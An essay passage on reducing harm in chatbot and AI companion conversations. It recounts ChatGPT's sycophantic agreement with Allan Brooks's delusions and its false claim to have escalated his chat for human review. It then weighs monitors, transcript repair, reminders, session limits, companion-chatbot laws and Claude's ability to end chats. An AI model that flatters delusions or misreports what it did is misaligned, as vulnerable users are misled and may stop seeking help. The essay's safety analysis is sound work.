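An alarm achieves nothing unless a person or program acts on it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation exceeded a million words over three weeks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed it with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

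Adler analyzed the transcripts using some classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and made public two months before the episode. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live chats at the time. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

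Brooks then tried to report the problem himself, with little effect. ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, it replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. False assurances like ChatGPT's could be dangerous because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. OpenAI told Fortune that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model responds to distress.

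The classifiers could have detected the problem with few resources, but OpenAI would also have had to decide what to do when they flagged a chat. A person could review the chat, a more careful model could take over, or the app could suggest starting a new one. OpenAI would also have needed to know how often the classifiers flag ordinary chats, since a flag raised for half of all users can't justify a drastic response.

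### Telling the model what the monitor found

One option is to pass the monitor's score to the model. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from the posts of Reddit users who often described experiences such as paranoia or feelings of unreality. The simulated users talked with three models for 34 turns, and a classifier rated how delusional the users' language was, from 0 to 1. In a second version of the test, each model received the user's current score before replying.

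| Model | Change in score per turn, model not told | Change in score per turn, model told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

With the score, the models stopped elaborating on the users' ideas and asked neutral questions instead. This weakens the link from the user's message to the model's reply without retraining. But another language model played the users, and it may have been easier to calm than real people. The study also mainly compared the score with no intervention, so a fixed instruction to be careful might have worked as well.

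The monitor read only the user's latest message. It would need to read Adrian's lines in Nora's case, because her messages might stay cheerful while his demands grew.

### Editing, summarizing and deleting

If a model continues what is in its transcript, the most direct remedy is to change the transcript. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared ways of doing this on factual questions. After a user had insisted on a wrong answer several times, with growing force, Shnaidman tried to restore the model's original behavior. He tested seven open models on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations, and counted a combination as recovered only if the model's answers were almost the same as without the pressure.

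| Attempted repair | Combinations recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction tells the model to disregard it | 2 |
| The model has to check its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A fresh statement of the task replaces it | 12 |
| The app deletes the conversation or the turns with pressure | 14 |

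Deleting only the most forceful turn did little. In the five combinations with the strongest effect, the full history raised the probability of the wrong answer by 46 percentage points. The increase was still 41 points without the most forceful turn and 28 points without the two most forceful. The effect disappeared only when all the turns with pressure were deleted.

The test used small models answering multiple-choice questions. The deleted turns contained both the user's claims and the model's replies, so the test doesn't show which of the two mattered. It still suggests that an app that removed only Adrian's harshest message would leave much of the pattern in place. Li and colleagues hope future methods will learn which of a model's replies to keep, play down or discard.

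For role-play, a summary is probably better than deleting everything, which would also delete the story. The summary would need to record the plot but not the habits. "Nora and Adrian met in Lisbon and have a dog" is harmless, but "Nora asks Adrian before she makes plans" would carry the rule into the next session. A separate program should write the summary, with instructions to omit demands, because a model playing Adrian might describe the relationship as he would.

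These limits don't undo the habits Nora has formed. Even if the app restores the gentle Adrian of the first evening, she may still message him when she arrives somewhere and apologize for going out, and those messages would give the model new evidence about what kind of couple they are. But starting fresh with a different model can help the user too. Brooks escaped his delusion with help from Google's Gemini, which had written none of the earlier replies.

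### Repeated instructions and pauses

An app can also leave the existing transcript unchanged and repeat its instructions, for example by adding a note before every tenth reply that Adrian must not tell Nora whom she can see. The app doesn't have to monitor the conversation or detect a problem to do this. Placing the rule close to the next reply counteracts the model's tendency to follow its own recent lines.

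In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely when a long context stated the relevant safety rule, but only 76.3% when the model had to recover the rule from the earlier history. Giving models the correct rule worked better than having them search for it. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that reminding models of the goal reduced drift in rewriting and customer service tasks, though the drift leveled off even without reminders. Both studies tested work tasks rather than role-played characters.

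Repeated reminders probably prevent a pattern better than they undo one. In Shnaidman's test, an instruction to disregard the earlier pressure rarely restored normal behavior. Reminders also have a limit in the simple equation for loop gain. If each reminder lowers the intensity of the model's next turn by 0.4 points, then with a gain of 0.8 the intensity settles at 3 instead of 5. With a gain of 1.1, it keeps growing, only more slowly, because the reminder subtracts a fixed amount while the loop multiplies the intensity.

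Pausing the story to speak out of character also affects the user. The app might ask Nora, for example, whether she really left the dinner. Her answer would provide the one fact that a monitor can't get from the transcript. The pause could also show her that Adrian, who three weeks ago asked her to write when she arrived, now expects her to ask before she makes plans. She might be pleased with that plot or surprised by it.

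None of the studies described here tested such a pause in role-play, so we can only guess at its effect. The closest evidence is the case in which Qwen moved back toward the Assistant persona after a user began asking practical questions. A pause could fail if users got used to clicking past it, or if the model wrote the pause message in character as Adrian.

### Session limits

A session limit depends only on elapsed time or the number of messages, and it temporarily stops every part of the feedback loop at once. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats in 2023, after finding that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Adler recommends a gentler version, in which the app nudges people to start new chats more often, and OpenAI says it encourages breaks during long sessions.

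Whether a session limit works depends on how much intensity carries over to the next session. In the loop with a gain of 1.1, intensity reaches 15.9 after ten turns. If every session ends there and the next starts from 1, intensity never goes higher. If memory carries over half of it, the second session starts at about 8 and ends at about 32, and later sessions go higher still. The peaks level off only if memory carries over less than about 42%. A company that limits sessions but keeps a detailed memory of the relationship may therefore do little to prevent escalation.

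Limits also miss short but frequent contact. Participants in the Australian study spent about ten minutes a day with their characters, and Nora could go along with all of Adrian's demands in less time than that.

### Reminders and what the law requires

New York requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The section doesn't define how long a break must be to restart the three-hour count. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

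California's SB 243 has a similar but narrower rule. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, in ETO AGORA, requires a notice every three hours that suggests a break and says the companion is not human, but only for users the operator knows are minors. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version would have required the reminder for all users.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who it covers |
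|---|---|---|
| New York, reminder | Start of a chat, then every three hours | All users |
| New York, crisis protocol | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | All users |
| California, reminder and suggested break | Every three hours | Known minors |
| California, crisis protocol | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | All users |
| California, limits on sexual content | Sexually explicit images, or telling a minor to engage in such conduct | Known minors |
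| Character.AI's own ban | Age under 18 | Minors |

Only the two reminder rules in the table depend on how long a conversation lasts. The others depend on content or age, and none depends on whether a character's behavior has worsened. An adult in New York whose AI companion gradually took control of her social life would get a notice every three hours if she chatted that long. California also requires operators to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Regulators will therefore learn about crises but not about slow escalation.

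Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people can know they are talking to an AI and still begin to treat it as a person, and that interrupting them hinders this growing attachment. That is plausible, but many attached users already know they are talking to an AI. The woman whose companion threatened to kill himself was upset even though she knew he wasn't real. Brooks knew he was using ChatGPT, and his false beliefs were about mathematics. Over roughly 300 hours of conversation, a notice every three hours would have told him about a hundred times that he was talking to an AI, which he had never doubted.

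Reminders could harm some people. Someone who feels that nobody else listens might take the reminder as proof of being alone, and someone who wishes to leave this world and join a character could find it painful to read that the character isn't part of it. A reminder that appears while someone is describing a crisis may seem like a rejection and lead them to stop talking about it. None of the studies described here measured these effects, or the benefit Bores expects. Researchers could run a randomized trial with adult volunteers, comparing the required reminder with a suggestion to take a break or call a friend, and ask participants afterward how lonely they felt.

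### Ending the conversation

The most drastic limit is to let the model end the chat. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in August 2025, mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that Claude may use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks for it. Claude is not supposed to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the model kept chatting when a reporter tried to provoke it.

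Anthropic's rule would never apply to Nora, because it applies when a user persists after the model refuses. Nora is friendly, and Adrian, the character, makes the demands. The rule would help her only if the character's conduct triggered it. Claude's users can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which is useful when the model has ended a chat by mistake. In a role-play, though, the new branch would keep all of the character's lines from before the edited message.

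An abrupt ending can hurt the user it is meant to protect, because someone who relies on a companion would lose it without warning, perhaps on a bad evening. Anthropic's exception for people at risk suggests that the company sees a similar danger. A companion app could end the storyline but let the user keep talking. It could explain, out of character, that it is stopping the scene, let the user save the story, and offer a new one with the character as he was at the start. If the user is in crisis, it should keep the conversation open and give crisis line details.

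### False alarms and privacy

False alarms would harm adult fiction most. Suppose that 1% of a companion app's replies are harmful and that a monitor performs as well as the one Liao and colleagues trained. Of 10,000 replies, it would catch 74 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 2,680 harmless ones, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Even if ordinary chats produced only a tenth as many false alarms, more than three quarters of the alarms would still be false.

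A monitor this unreliable can justify adding an instruction that the user never sees, because a mistake would do little more than make the reply slightly milder, but it can't justify ending people's stories. A pause is more disruptive than a hidden instruction and less disruptive than an ending. Adults who have chosen a dark romance could reasonably ask for fewer pauses, as long as the app still checks now and then whether events in the story are also happening in their lives.

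Monitoring also requires a program to read some of the most private things people write. Shimgekar and colleagues point out that a score for delusional language is close to health data, and that advertisers or others could use it to exploit vulnerable people. They call for consent and clear information about what a system infers. A running total would reduce the risk, since the app could store one number per conversation and discard the separate scores. Human review is more intrusive. Although Brooks begged for it, many users would be horrified if a stranger read their romantic messages.

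The rules for minors create a different privacy problem. California's duties apply when an operator knows that a user is underage, which gives operators a reason not to find out. If lawmakers required proof of age instead, every adult who wanted to role-play with a jealous boyfriend character might have to show identification first.
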